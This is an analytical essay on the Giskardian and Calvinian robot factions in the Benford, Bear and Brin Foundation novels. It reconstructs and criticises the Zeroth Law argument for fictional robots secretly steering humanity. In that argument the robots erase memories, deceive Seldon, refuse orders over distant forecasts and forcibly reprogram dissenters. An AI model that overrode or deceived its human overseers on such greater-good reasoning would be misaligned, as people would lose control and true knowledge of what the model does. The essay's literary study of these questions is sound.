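# Calvinian and Giskardian robots in the Second Foundation Trilogy

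## The Laws of Robotics, R. Daneel Olivaw and the commission for three new novels

The Second Foundation Trilogy is a series of three science fiction novels by Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin, published between 1997 and 1999 and authorized by Isaac Asimov's estate. In the future Asimov had imagined before his death in 1992, humanity fills the galaxy and robots guide it without its knowledge. The trilogy divides these robots into opposing factions. The Giskardians hold that a robot's highest duty is to humanity as a whole, and that this duty permits them to steer history in secret. The Calvinians deny that this duty exists and believe robots should obey people and tell them the truth about their past.

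### The Three Laws and the Zeroth Law

Asimov's robots think with "positronic" brains, and their makers build the Three Laws of Robotics into every brain. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, except those that conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

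When two laws conflict, a robot follows the higher-ranked one. If its owner sends it into a furnace to fetch a tool, it goes, because obedience outranks survival. If the owner tells it to strike a neighbor, it refuses, because the ban on harm outranks obedience. If the owner tells it to stand still while a child drowns in a canal, it disobeys and jumps in, because the First Law also forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction. This duty to act matters a good deal once robots start to think about more than the person in front of them.

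Under the Zeroth Law, so numbered because it ranks above the First, a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. It is the First Law with "humanity" in place of "a human being", and it adds an exception to every lower law. A robot may now injure a person or refuse any order if it judges that humanity would otherwise suffer. Because of the inaction clause, it must also act if it foresees a danger to humanity. A robot can easily see a child in a canal, but it has to work out whether humanity will be harmed, often by forecasting what will happen to people not yet born. Giskardian robots accept the Zeroth Law, while Calvinians keep to the original three.

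Asimov introduced the Zeroth Law in *Robots and Empire* (1985). Two robots, R. Daneel Olivaw and R. Giskard Reventlov (the R. stands for "Robot"), discover that a roboticist named Kelden Amadiro plans to destroy Earth's population by making the planet's crust radioactive. The First Law keeps them from attacking him. Daneel's old partner, the detective Elijah Baley, had consoled him from his deathbed with the thought that one man's life is a single thread in a tapestry, and Daneel gradually arrives at a law that protects humanity as a whole. Giskard, who can secretly read and adjust minds, acts on it first by altering Amadiro's brain. He then lets Amadiro's assistant start a slower version of the same process, over decades instead of years, because he expects that people driven off Earth will settle the galaxy with new vigor. He also removes the assistant's memory of having done it. Giskard's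 uncertainty about whether humanity will benefit destroys his brain, but he first passes his mental powers to Daneel. Much of the robots' later quarrel is over the kind of thing Giskard does here, when he lets humanity's home planet become uninhabitable because of a forecast and leaves no human who remembers how it happened.

Daneel first appears in *The Caves of Steel*, which *Galaxy* magazine serialized in 1953, as a detective's partner and the first robot that nobody can tell from a man. By Asimov's last novels he is about twenty thousand years old, has replaced his body and his brain, and works through other hidden robots. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), he runs the Galactic Empire as its First Minister under the name Eto Demerzel. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set centuries later, human travelers find him at a base on the Moon and learn how much of history he has arranged. He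 intends humanity to become Galaxia, one mind shared by the whole galaxy and grown from a planet called Gaia.

### Hari Seldon, psychohistory and the two Foundations

The Galactic Empire originally had no robots. It comes from a separate series about a mathematician named Hari Seldon, which Asimov began in 1942 in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. Seldon lives on Trantor, the Empire's capital, a planet almost entirely roofed in metal. He invents psychohistory, a mathematics for predicting the behavior of very large populations, which David Langford, in a review on his site Ansible, calls "a superpowered hybrid of statistics and sociology".

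Seldon's psychohistory treats people like molecules in a gas. Nobody can predict where one molecule will go next, but the pressure of the whole gas follows a simple equation because the individual motions average out. At a 1996 panel, published as Bear, Benford and Brin (1997), *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation*, Brin paraphrased the argument by saying that free will cancels out over a quadrillion people. Benford, a physicist, added that a gas is not a very good model for a society, and he built his own version of psychohistory on chaotic interactions instead. Asimov's stories also show a weakness in the model, because a single person with unusual powers can upset the averages. The Mule, a mutant who controls minds, throws off Seldon's predictions.

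Seldon calculates that the Empire will fall and that nobody can prevent it, but that he can shorten the dark age that follows. The Seldon Plan relies on two colonies. The first Foundation, about a hundred thousand exiles, goes to Terminus, a bare planet at the galaxy's edge, supposedly to compile an encyclopedia but really to grow into a second empire over a thousand years. The Second Foundation is a secret group of mathematicians and psychologists who watch for deviations and nudge events back on course. In the opening chapters of *Foundation's Triumph*, Brin adds that its founders recruit mentalics, people able to sense and alter the emotions and memories of others, and intend them to marry into the psychohistorians' families. Brin's aged Seldon worries that he has planned an empire ruled by a cabal of psychics, and the possibility that they will be kind does not comfort him.

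Asimov joined the two series only in the 1980s. The editors Lester and Judy-Lynn del Rey thought readers would prefer them separate, but his editors at Doubleday encouraged the merger. He then had to explain where the robots had been during the millennia of the Empire, when nobody mentions them, and his answer was that they had been in charge. Langford observes in the Ansible review that Asimov, a confirmed skeptic who scoffed at conspiracy theories, therefore had to invent a conspiracy of mind-controlling robots spanning most of human history.

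### The commission and its rules

In 1995 Bear, Benford and Brin signed with HarperCollins and the Asimov estate to write new Foundation novels. Benford and Brin told the 1996 audience that they had refused the job at first, and Bear joked that nobody had given him the chance to refuse. In *An Extended Vacation on Trantor*, Bear writes that he was reluctant because his style was very different from Asimov's and the series was an icon. He adds that the offer had the support of Asimov's widow, Janet, and of his agent, Ralph Vicinanza. By then Benford and Brin had agreed to write the first and last books, which left Bear the middle one.

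The novels were written in the order of Seldon's life. Benford covered his rise in politics, Bear the period around his trial, and Brin his last months. When the three met on April 12, 1996, at the Eaton Conference on Science Fiction and Fantasy Literature in Riverside, California, Benford had a manuscript, Brin had a detailed outline, and Bear had barely started. Bear complained that the other two were elephants who had trampled the field and left him very few blades of grass. Benford and Brin, at least, worked closely together. By Benford's half-joking account, he took ideas about the Empire's social classes that Brin had e-mailed him and put them straight into his book.

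Their rule about fidelity bears directly on the dispute between the robots. Brin explained that the new novels had to respect events in Asimov's books but did not have to accept everything that "some particular character" had said about them, because a character may be repeating hearsay or may have an interest in the matter. The three writers applied the same rule to one another's novels. Brin could not undo anything that unambiguously happened in Benford's novel, such as the destruction of Trantor's Junin district, but he was not bound by the opinions of Benford's characters.

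Much of what Asimov's readers know about Daneel's motives comes from Daneel himself. Under this rule, the new authors could treat his explanations as claims rather than facts. They had to accept that he created Gaia, but they could doubt the reasons he gave for it and introduce other robots who doubted them too.

Bear found a neat way to explain smaller discrepancies. Asimov and Benford head their chapters with extracts from the 116th edition of an imaginary *Encyclopedia Galactica*, while Bear quotes the 117th, which came out thirty-four years later. As the Asimov Reviews page on *Foundation and Chaos* points out, a contradiction can then be explained as the progress of scholarship. Brin's opening chapter also quotes the 117th edition.

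### The three novels

*Foundation's Fear* (1997) is set between the first two parts of Asimov's own *Forward the Foundation*. Daneel has left the post of First Minister, and the Emperor Cleon I wants Seldon to succeed him, but a powerful rival, Betan Lamurk, also wants the office. Attempts on Seldon's life drive him from Trantor with his wife, Dors Venabili, a robot assigned to protect him, and for a time they hide by projecting their minds into the bodies of chimpanzees. On Trantor, Seldon's colleague Yugo Amaryl has found two sims, computer simulations of historical persons, of Joan of Arc and Voltaire. Programmers preparing them for a public debate on faith and reason give them too much capacity, and they escape into the planet's computer network, where they find the remnants of alien civilizations. According to Langford and the Asimov Reviews page on *Foundation's Fear*, robots had gone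 through the galaxy ahead of human settlers and wiped out other intelligent life to make it safe for them. The surviving aliens want revenge. The "tik-toks", simple machines that do much of Trantor's work, revolt. Seldon reaches an agreement with the aliens and becomes First Minister.

Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998) covers the same weeks as the opening story of Asimov's original *Foundation*. Seldon is about to stand trial for treason because he has predicted the Empire's fall, and he expects a verdict that will send his followers to Terminus. The first chapter finds him alone on a tower a month before the trial. He misses Daneel, who has made him unable to speak of him to any other human. Several hunts and conspiracies surround the trial. Farad Sinter, a courtier, suspects that the old legends of meddling robots are true, and he employs Vara Liso, a mentalic who has deserted Seldon's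 secret group. Imperial troops pursue Klia Asgar, a young woman with similar powers. Lodovik Trema (spelled Lodovic by Brin), one of Daneel's trusted lieutenants, loses the Laws in an accident in space. A party of robots hostile to Daneel's methods decides that Seldon must be stopped. Readers of Asimov know from the start that these robots must fail, because Daneel is still at work on the Moon centuries later.

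In Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999), Seldon has recorded his last messages for Terminus and has nothing left to do. A minor bureaucrat, Horis Antic, sends him an amateurish chart of soil types and molecular currents in space. Seldon lays it over a map of chaos worlds, planets that burst into rapid invention and then collapse into violence, and finds a fifteen percent correlation that he cannot explain. He slips away on an expedition to investigate. In the other main thread, Dors accepts a truce and a gift from Lodovik, whom she thinks Daneel should have destroyed, and what she learns turns her against Daneel's orders. Several groups of robots pursue Seldon, hoping that a man of his standing will settle their differences. One group carries him off to Earth and offers to send him five hundred years into the future. Reviewers describe the purpose of this journey differently. According to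 Asimov Reviews, Seldon would arrive when Daneel reveals his real plan for humanity, and would judge him. According to Kirkus Reviews, the journey would safeguard the Seldon Plan. The two purposes may well belong to different stages of one plot.

### Where the factions got their names

The names honor two of Asimov's characters. Giskard died from the first use of the Zeroth Law, and Susan Calvin is the pioneering roboticist of the early stories. Their use as faction names, though, comes from the sequels. Brin used both names in a religious sense at the Eaton panel in April 1996. He called the Giskardian robots "heretics" who had come up with a new testament, the Zeroth Law. To answer them with a counter-reformation, he planned to bring in robots from Solaria, one of the oldest human colonies. These robots would be weaker than Daneel and terrified of him, and would call themselves "Calvinian,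 or Calvinist". They revere Susan Calvin and hold that there is no Zeroth Law, and that people ought to be obeyed and to know the truth about their past. The pun on John Calvin, the Protestant reformer, fits a faction that wants to return to the original text.

The speakers helped edit the transcript before *Science Fiction Studies* printed it in March 1997, so its exact wording may date from after the panel. The published transcript still precedes Bear's novel by about a year.

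Brin had meant his Calvinians to appear at the end of Seldon's life, in his own book, but they appeared first in Bear's. Steven H Silver, in his review of *Foundation and Chaos*, credits Bear with introducing "several factions of robots", names the Giskardians and the Calvinians as the most notable, and says the robots take up so much of the story that *Foundation and Robots* would have been a more accurate title. Bear's page for the novel mentions robots who have begun to question Daneel's strategy but doesn't name a faction. Brin's page for *Foundation's Triumph* also places the beginnings of robotic rebellion in Bear's volume.

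Benford's *Foundation's Fear* very probably doesn't use the names "Calvinian" or "Giskardian". Reviews of the novel by Kirkus, Langford, Silver and the Asimov Reviews page mention no division among the robots. TV Tropes' long inventory of the novel covers how Daneel and Dors cope with the Laws, but mentions neither faction. These omissions don't prove that the names are missing from a novel of 160,000 words, but they make it unlikely that the factions have any part in the plot. The accounts that describe a grudge against the robots attribute it to the surviving aliens.

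In Brin's volume, the charge of heresy has shifted to the Calvinians. Dors considers the "calvinian" group to which her pilot once belonged heretical, and she uses "giskardian" for the mental powers that Daneel gives some of his robots. She takes it for granted that there are "Four Laws of Robotics". A year before the pilot takes her to meet Lodovik, Daneel's forces had captured thirty of the dissidents and shipped them toward a secret repair world, where they were to undergo conversion until they accepted the Zeroth Law. Lodovik hijacked the ship before it arrived.

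## The Giskardian case for guarding humanity in secret

Dors Venabili defies Daneel's orders in *Foundation's Triumph*, but she still holds to his law. Brin has her conclude that humanity's good must come before that of individual people, that Daneel was right about this, and that the early Calvinians were "simply wrong". She is upset, though, by how he and Giskard went about it. Her premise that humanity comes first is the first step of an argument that runs roughly as follows.

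1. Humanity as a whole can come to harm, and its good outranks the good of any one person.
2. Robots can foresee some of these harms.
3. A robot that foresees a harm to humanity and does nothing breaks the Zeroth Law.
4. Knowing that they had guardians would itself do people harm.
5. So robots must guide humanity, and they must do it in secret.

Giskard's decision about Earth shows how much the first step can permit. In Reger's reading (*Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, 2025), Giskard and Daneel also expected the decision to end a kind of cold war between Earth and the Spacers, the long-lived people of its old colonies. In the opening chapters of Brin's novel, Seldon reads in an old children's encyclopedia that nearly a billion of Earth's vast population got off the planet in time. A Giskardian can admit that the loss of life was terrible and still think the decision was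 justified, because the galaxy later held quadrillions of people.

A robot needs foresight to make such calculations, and Giskard lacked it. As Wikipedia's *R. Daneel Olivaw* explains, he could point to a person but not to "humanity", so he could not tell whether he had helped or hurt it. He and Daneel had imagined a science of human behavior that would let robots apply the Zeroth Law by calculation, and Seldon's psychohistory is that science. The robots probably had a rough version long before Seldon. In the panel discussion that Bear and colleagues published, Brin asks how else they could have designed an empire to last fifteen thousand years. But Brin's Seldon privately doubts that his Plan will still be working in five hundred years. A Giskardian would take this as a reason for the guardians to stay and correct the course, and it is hard to see what failure they would accept as a reason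 to leave.

The ban on inaction then prevents a robot from waiting for evidence of a threat. In Brin's second chapter, Dors has no evidence that Lodovik plans to hurt anyone, but she reasons that his private ethics might one day lead him to, and concludes that the First and Zeroth Laws compel her to act.

Brin's opening chapters show the robots hiding but don't explain why knowing about them would harm people, so the fourth step is a reconstruction. One likely reason is that a forecast can stop working once people hear it. Brin (2023), in *Isaac Asimov, Karl Marx & the Hari Seldon Paradox*, quotes a reader who calls this Seldon's Paradox and illustrates it with Marx. Marx predicted that workers would sink into misery and unrest. Capitalists who took him seriously supported reforms to keep the middle class stable, and the prediction failed. A galaxy that knew its own forecast might make it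 fail in the same way, and the robots would have to guess again, as Giskard did. Another possible reason is dependence. The Spacers, as Reger notes, grew complacent in their abundance, and people who knew they had an immortal protector might stop looking after themselves.

The case for secrecy depends on this fourth step, the claim that the knowledge does harm. The other premises would equally allow Daneel to govern openly, as an adviser whom people knew and could question. The support for the claim is weak. In the Marx example, people used a warning to escape the disaster, so the knowledge made the forecast wrong without hurting them. Seldon has kept the robots' secret for decades, married one of them, and counted them among his closest friends, and the knowledge doesn't seem to have injured him. A Giskardian can fairly answer that one discreet mathematician proves little about quadrillions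 of people, but nobody can find out how the rest would react while the robots stay hidden.

### An empire built to stay calm

Asimov took the fall of his Galactic Empire from Edward Gibbon's history of Rome, but Brin thinks the robots would have preferred China as a model. He told the panel that Giskard would see imperial China as the most stable period in human history, with conservative values, a civil service based on merit, honest eunuchs, and a class system that took account of human nature.

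Daneel's robot followers are like court eunuchs, who could hold great power without founding dynasties because they had no children to leave it to. Brin describes the robots as sterile and loyal but "relentlessly manipulative". The comparison helps the Giskardian case because the other candidates for secret rule in Asimov's galaxy, the mentalics of the Second Foundation, have children and would pass on both their position and their powers.

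Brin and Benford worked out the social order together. Their robots know they can't stop people from wanting to rise in the world, so they give each kind of ambition a harmless outlet. Citizens and gentry have large families and compete for rank in traditional ways, and the aristocrats believe they are in charge. The real administrators are a third order, the bureaucrats or Grays, who are disciplined, honest and unimaginative. Clever people become meritocrats, who wear academic gowns, compete over whose idea is bigger, and are pressured not to have children. Artists and individualists make up the fifth order, the eccentrics. Society rewards them for revealing themselves, then keeps them apart and makes sure they don't have children either. This continues for hundreds of generations, so the Empire's population descends mainly from its less original people.

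Brin's opening chapters show some of what life is like in this system. Horis Antic is a Gray, an inspector in the Imperial Soil Service. He is delighted when Seldon calls his theory "innovative", a word that many imperial citizens would take as an insult. But he asks Seldon to contact him at home, because the research has nothing to do with his job and he would rather his superiors didn't hear of it. Seldon, a high-ranking meritocrat, would like to neglect his guild dues, but he pays them because he doesn't want to be an ordinary citizen again at his age. When the eccentrics hold an exhibition for the Emperor, one of Seldon's colleagues attends to measure how decadent their work has become.

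Brin adds a cruder tool, devices that orbit all twenty-five million inhabited worlds and control emotion. Nobody notices them for tens of thousands of years, which is hard to believe.

Brin also told the panel that the Empire could not have stayed stable for so long without eliminating renaissances and completely suppressing the invention of robots. The two policies are largely the same. Seldon gathers from the encyclopedia that Earth was a chaos world several times, and that one of these outbreaks produced Daneel's kind. Any planet free to repeat Earth's creative periods might build its own robots, and its inventors would then know what to look for. As First Minister, Seldon put down such outbreaks and arranged for his successors to do the same. Joseph Miller, the panel's moderator, thought that a feudal society that could suppress renaissances need not be unstable. He knew of one that had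 lasted fifteen hundred years, but he wasn't sure that one could last fifteen thousand.

The Empire has also forgotten Earth. Seldon reads an encyclopedia that Daneel gave him, *A Child's Book of Knowledge*, which dates from 2757 and is illegal to own under the Archives Law. He recognizes Rome, Buddha and "Shake Spear" from oral tradition, and the stories of Pinocchio and Frankenstein have survived almost unchanged. He had never heard of Columbus, Einstein or Susan Calvin, whom only the robots remembered. He notices that this children's book would have been too hard for nearly all of his schoolmates, and he wonders how such capable people lost their past.

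It isn't clear how much of this forgetting the robots caused. The encyclopedia treats Earth's ruin as a mystery, which is consistent with Giskard's removal of the one guilty memory. But Brin also describes a long dark age of petty wars in which memories faded without any obvious help from robots. Zompist's *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* holds the robots responsible for an "appalling destruction" of archives and doubts that they could have done it. They would have had to find every book, film, scripture and trivia game that mentioned Earth, on twenty-five million worlds. A few guards outside the solar system could have turned visitors away with far less effort. If robots could have kept their secret without destroying humanity's records, the argument for secrecy doesn't excuse the destruction.

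### Why Daneel wants Galaxia

By Seldon's time, the design is failing. Brin compared the Empire to a nice crib with a nice bottle, and told the panel that humanity had begun to outgrow it. More and more planets are turning into chaos worlds. Daneel therefore supports the Seldon Plan, but only for as long as he needs it. Seldon suspects this. In the palace woods, he imagines the trees jeering that a greater mind has another plan, which will use his for a while and then make psychohistory meaningless.

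The other plan is Galaxia. In Brin's account, Daneel wants it because it would end the "fractious individualism" that keeps producing violence and confusion, and because it would make humanity mature enough to do without a guardian, so that he could rest. Galaxia would also make the Zeroth Law easier for robots to follow. Giskard could not point to humanity, but Galaxia would be a single being. A robot could observe it, and even ask whether something had harmed it.

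Asimov supplied other reasons through Golan Trevize, a traveler from the first Foundation. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), Trevize must decide whether the galaxy should come under the first Foundation, the Second Foundation, or a shared mind called Galaxia, and he uneasily chooses Galaxia. In *Foundation and Earth*, he decides the choice was right because Galaxia will end war and because only a humanity that cannot turn against itself could resist an invader from another galaxy. Reger adds that the people of Gaia remain aware of themselves as individuals while sharing the group's consciousness, so Asimov could regard Galaxia as unity without an emperor. Zompist calls Trevize's position "weaselly" because Trevize thinks Galaxia is the best solution but doesn't want to be part of it.

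Brin doesn't think much of Galaxia either. He told the panel that it seems to end the adventure of human individuality, and he called Gaia "a robot's idea of deification". He was planning a scene in which Daneel tells Seldon that, since humans are so determined to become gods, the robots will design a godhood for them.

### Daneel as tragic figure, taskmaster and saint

Bear, in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, describes Daneel as "a sort of one-robot Illuminati", but also as a tragic figure weighed down by history, neither human nor entirely robot. Bear sees most of Asimov's robots as innocent, like perpetual children. When one goes wrong, the cause is usually a contradiction in the Three Laws or an unexpected mutation. A robot under the Zeroth Law can't be innocent in this way, because it has to interpret its circumstances and decide when humanity's good justifies hurting someone. Bear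 concludes that such a robot needs the equivalent of a conscience. He doubts that Daneel would welcome this burden, but Daneel is a robot and cannot resign, so he must serve "forever and ever". On this reading, he wants Galaxia partly so that he can stop serving.

Brin's Daneel shows signs of such a conscience. He has spared Lodovik, which Dors attributes to some inner conflict. Seldon thinks the word "person" fits Daneel better than it fits most humans he has known. The encyclopedia, a gift from Daneel, gives Seldon something useful to do in his last months.

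Still, Daneel tends to be kind to Seldon when Seldon is useful. Three robot bodyguards protect Seldon until he has taped his last message for Terminus, then leave him in the recording studio with a promise that Daneel will visit before the end. In the opening chapter of Bear's novel, which Powell's reproduces, Seldon imagines being overjoyed to see Daneel again and then venting some of his anger at the restrictions Daneel has placed on him. He thinks of Daneel as the best of friends and "the most compelling of taskmasters".

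Reviewers also differ about Daneel. Silver finds that his long history in Asimov's novels makes it hard to see his opponents as anything but subversive, and thinks Bear keeps Daneel off-stage for most of the book partly to give them a fair hearing. Zompist thinks Daneel's unfailing politeness makes the robots' role creepier.

Daneel's warmest admirer is the Joan of Arc sim, a computer program that Dors carries in a piece of dark cloth. Dors consults her before meeting Lodovik because she misses talking things over with Seldon. Joan takes the robots for angels, since they are immortal and think only of serving fallen humanity, and she recognizes in Daneel an apostle of "chaste goodness and saintly self-sacrifice". Her praise is sincere, and Daneel has indeed given twenty thousand years to other people's welfare. But Joan also mentions that her beloved France is now a poisoned wasteland, apparently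 without connecting this with Daneel and Giskard. She isn't a careful judge. She tells Dors to go to the meeting before hearing any details, and when Dors protests that she doesn't believe in God, Joan advises her to put her faith in the Zeroth Law instead.

### The reversal of master and servant

Giskardians face one objection that doesn't depend on Calvinian beliefs. They agree that robots exist to serve people, yet under Daneel a few powerful robots remember the past and decide the future. The humans they serve are as numerous and powerless as insects, in Brin's comparison, and control neither their memory nor their destiny. Brin thinks Asimov noticed this reversal of master and servant himself and invented Gaia as a way out of it. The objection is serious for Giskardians because the Zeroth Law forbids every kind of harm to humanity, so if losing its memory and self-government harms humanity,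 the guardians are breaking their own law.

Brin likened the arrangement to Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids*, in which robots protect people so thoroughly that people have almost nothing left to do. Daneel's version is better hidden. Brin said that people may still "cut our own meat" and believe that they are in charge.

Asimov put the two reactions side by side in his 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict". As Reger recounts, Susan Calvin and the world co-ordinator, Stephen Byerly, discover that the Machines running Earth's economy have been quietly sidelining anti-robot movements for humanity's greater good. Byerly is horrified, but Calvin finds it wonderful because it means people can now avoid every conflict. In this story, Calvin, whom the Calvinians revere, takes the Giskardian side.

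A Giskardian would first reply that somebody will rule in any case. Asimov argued in a 1987 magazine editorial that either a distant bureaucrat or the neighborhood bully would govern him, and he preferred the bureaucrat. In his galaxy, the alternatives to the robots include a warlike first Foundation and a Second Foundation of hereditary psychics. Daneel has no heirs to enrich and would like to retire, so he can claim to be a servant even though he gives the orders.

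The other reply is that the reversal is temporary. In Brin's account of Asimov's idea, Galaxia would restore humanity's memory and its authority over the robots. This is a better answer if the robots really do give up control, but Brin has described the outcome in two ways. In 2015 he wrote that Galaxia would allow Daneel to step aside. At the 1996 panel, he had pictured a simple and predictable god with the robots "still guiding us from the wings". In that version, the robots would go on managing a master they had designed. If Daneel does step aside, he returns authority to a mind that didn't exist when he took it, and that appeals to him mainly because it would cause less trouble than humans do. The quadrillions who lived and died under the Empire never get their memory back, and their descendants recover theirs only by joining that mind.

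## The Calvinian case for obeying people and telling them their past

Under Daneel's plan, people regain their memory and authority only by becoming Galaxia, whereas the Calvinians would return both without that change. At the 1996 panel that Bear and colleagues published, Brin gave the Calvinians a creed that denies the Zeroth Law. Under it, people should have authority over their own lives and know their past, and robots should obey them.

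Calvinians reject the Zeroth Law, so they must obey people unless obeying would hurt somebody. Their belief that people should be told their past needs a separate argument, because the Three Laws don't require a robot to volunteer the truth. A robot must answer if someone orders it to, but people who don't know that robots exist can't order one to explain itself.

### Harm that somebody can see

Brin gave little of the reasoning behind the creed, but Daneel himself supplies a good premise for it in *Foundation and Earth*. When Trevize asks how robots decide what injures humanity as a whole, Daneel admits that in practice they never could. He explains that a robot can estimate and judge an injury to a person because a person is a concrete object, but "Humanity is an abstraction."

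A Calvinian could add that if a robot breaks a man's arm, he cries out, a doctor examines the arm, and anyone can tell the robot that it did wrong. But the results of letting Earth become uninhabitable so that more vigorous people will settle the galaxy take thousands of years to arrive. Even then, nobody can say what would have happened otherwise, since the settlers might have gone anyway. A robot that sticks to harm it can see will still make mistakes, but people can point them out in time for it to stop.

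The Calvinians can also argue that a Giskardian robot doesn't serve people, because it obeys only when it already agrees. Suppose the governor of an imperial planet orders a robot to open a locked archive. A robot with only three laws must do so unless it thinks the contents would hurt someone, and the governor can ask who. A Giskardian robot can refuse because the archive might unsettle the galaxy in eight hundred years, and the governor has no way to argue with that. Almost any order might affect the distant future, so the robot can refuse almost any order on these grounds. Brin made much the same complaint at the panel, saying that the Zeroth Law lets the Giskardians do anything they can rationalize as good for humanity in the long run.

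A Giskardian could answer that doctors and ships' pilots also refuse foolish orders, and people still think of them as serving their patients and passengers. But a patient can change doctors, while nobody in the Empire can dismiss Daneel, and hardly anybody knows he exists.

Seldon's situation shows what the Calvinians object to. In the chapter of Bear's novel on the Powell's site, Daneel has imposed a silence on Seldon that also keeps him from telling the whole truth about Dors. He is an old man grieving for his wife, and he can't explain to anyone who she was. The silence harms one identifiable person, who resents it. Under the Three Laws alone, Seldon could order Daneel to lift the restriction, and Daneel could refuse only by showing that lifting it would hurt someone. The Zeroth Law lets Daneel leave it in place by citing the good of humanity.

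Concealment also damages people's thinking. Elisabeth Carey, in her review of *Foundation's Triumph* for the New England Science Fiction Association, explains that the Seldon Plan rests on incomplete facts and mistaken assumptions about human nature, and that Daneel deliberately deceived Seldon about them. She grants that he had the best motives, but complains that he looks for the safest path for humanity and that his laws keep him from really distinguishing it from the best one.

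In Brin's opening chapters, Seldon stops at an ornamental garden where lichen grows in mathematical patterns, and he notices empty patches that it always turns away from for no visible reason. They remind him of effects in his own equations that damp down forces that ought to make his models break down. He has been trying to explain these effects for most of his career. If devices in orbit have been calming every inhabited planet, he may have spent decades looking for a law of human nature to explain something machines were causing. A Calvinian could reasonably argue that people can't find out what they are like without knowing what robots have done to them.

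### An old faith in hiding

Brin compared the Calvinians to a persecuted faith as well as a counter-reformation. He told the panel that they have been on the run for fifteen thousand years and are "in a sense" the Jews of the Galaxy, holding on to the old religion. The two comparisons don't fit together very well. The historical Counter-Reformation was the work of a powerful church and opposed reformers such as John Calvin, while Brin's Calvinians are weak and frightened.

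The Calvinians still have the older claim in both comparisons. Human engineers put the Three Laws into robots' brains, whereas Giskard and Daneel arrived at the Zeroth Law by reasoning about those laws. A Calvinian can therefore regard it as some robots' opinion about robotics. That opinion may still be right, since the engineers were thinking of factories and households, and a Giskardian can say they would have written different laws for a galaxy. But the Zeroth Law overrides every instruction the engineers gave, so a robot ought to be very sure of it before adding it on its own authority.

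Solaria, where Brin planned to find his Calvinians, is an awkward origin for robots that defend humanity. In Asimov's novels, the Solarians teach their robots that only people with a Solarian accent are human, so the robots can harm or even kill other people without breaking the Three Laws. By the time of *Foundation and Earth*, the Solarians have changed their own bodies so much that they are practically another species, and their guardian robots protect nobody else.

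This weakens the Calvinian contrast between concrete people and abstract humanity, because somebody has to tell the robot who counts as a person. The Calvinians can correctly reply that everyone can at least see the traveler's body, but that wouldn't help the traveler.

### The hidden group in *Foundation and Chaos*

Bear used the Calvinians before Brin did. An unsigned review, *Foundation and Chaos by Greg Bear*, describes their battle with Daneel's robots as one of the main plot lines and adds that the novel may contain more dialogue between robots than all the other Foundation novels combined.

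The group seems to try to recruit Klia Asgar. According to Asimov Reviews, she works as a courier in the underworld of Dahl, a district of Trantor, until Imperial troops begin to hunt her. A mysterious man in green claims to share her powers and to represent a group of "brothers and sisters" who can give her life new meaning. According to a Spanish summary on LibraryThing's *Fondation et chaos* page, the Calvinians recruit mentalics to confront Daneel and remove psychohistory from Seldon's mind. The summary is careless, since it calls the mentalics robots and confuses Seldon with Demerzel. But its account of the plot matches Brin's mention of a Calvinian group that schemed against Seldon's project, and the man in green is very probably working for them.

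Until human mentalics appeared, only Daneel and a few other robots had mentalic powers, so the weaker Calvinians needed people like Klia to stand up to him. They target Seldon because the Giskardians rely on psychohistory to calculate humanity's good.

The plan is very hard to reconcile with Calvinian principles, though. Seldon is an individual human being whose injuries a robot can judge, and he has given his life to this science. Taking it out of his mind would be much like what Giskard did to Amadiro, with a similar excuse, a prediction about what one man's work will do to everybody else. Asimov's later robots can weigh one injury against another, and some are surgeons who cut a patient to prevent something worse, but a surgeon normally operates for the patient's benefit and with the patient's agreement.

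The scheme fails, and Seldon gets the verdict he wanted. When Brin's novel opens about a year later, Klia has married another powerful mentalic, Brann, and they live on a planet called Smushell, where Dors has disguised them as minor gentry. The couple are safe and happy. Dors guards Klia with defenses far stronger than any likely threat and encourages her and Brann to have as many babies as possible. Daneel thinks this is important, but Dors finds his reasons obscure. Presumably he wants the children's mentalic powers. If the man in green was a Calvinian recruiter, the Calvinians had earlier wanted Klia for her own.

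Daneel sent his thirty Calvinian captives to a repair world for conversion, though they never arrived. He was treating their belief in the original laws as a mechanical fault. A Giskardian can defend this, because robots who wreck the Seldon Plan endanger humanity, and changing their minds is gentler than destroying them. But Daneel and Giskard reached the Zeroth Law by reasoning, and a repair world seems unsuited to persuading the captives the same way. The Calvinians might also notice that Daneel treats their disagreement much as he treats human memory.

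Readers may not feel much sympathy for the captives. Silver's remark that Daneel's long history makes his opponents look subversive applies even more strongly to Brin's opening chapters than to the novel Silver was reviewing. Readers learn about the thirty captives from Dors, Daneel's agent and the wife of the man whose work they tried to ruin. But the reviewer at Asimov Reviews, who had never been entirely comfortable with a robot commandeering human history, was glad to see other robots object.

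### Splinter sects on both sides

Mark L. Olson, who reviewed Brin's novel for the same association as Carey, reports that by then the Calvinians and the Zeroth Law robots have both splintered into many groups, and that Daneel's is the largest and best organized. He calls the schisms "brilliant" and thinks robots really would have divided this way. Asimov Reviews found the factions hard to keep straight and compared them to the many nearly identical parties of Judean rebels in *Monty Python's Life of Brian*.

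Some of the divisions follow the wording of the First Law quite closely. Some First Law robots stress the ban on injuring people and want to stay out of human politics altogether, because any interference might hurt someone without their knowing it. Others stress the ban on inaction and think robots should set up an open dictatorship to protect everyone from conflict and disaster.

Neither robots who stay out of human affairs nor robots who rule openly as dictators would fully practice Brin's original creed. Robots who stay out respect people's authority over their own lives, but if they do so consistently, they also leave people ignorant of their past. Open dictators would at least be honest about who was in charge, but people would have no more authority than they have under Daneel.

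A small group on the Giskardian side extends the Zeroth Law. These robots reason that if humanity outranks a single human, sentience in general must outrank humanity. Their "Minus One Law" forbids a robot to harm sentience or allow it to come to harm, and they condemn Daneel for sacrificing robots and alien species for human welfare. Their argument is awkward for a Giskardian to reject because it has the same form as the one that produced the Zeroth Law. A Calvinian would see it as a good reason not to adopt the Zeroth Law in the first place.

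### What the inaction clause requires

The robots who favor dictatorship expose a weakness in the Calvinian position. They don't believe in a Zeroth Law either, but the First Law already requires them to prevent harm, and there are quadrillions of people to protect. A robot can add up the dangers to individuals until they amount to something very like a danger to humanity.

Jack Williamson's humanoids, which Brin compared with Daneel's robots, show how far robots can take the duty to protect people. Their directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men From Harm." It includes obedience and doesn't mention humanity as a whole, yet the humanoids feel bound to prevent even unhappiness and stress.

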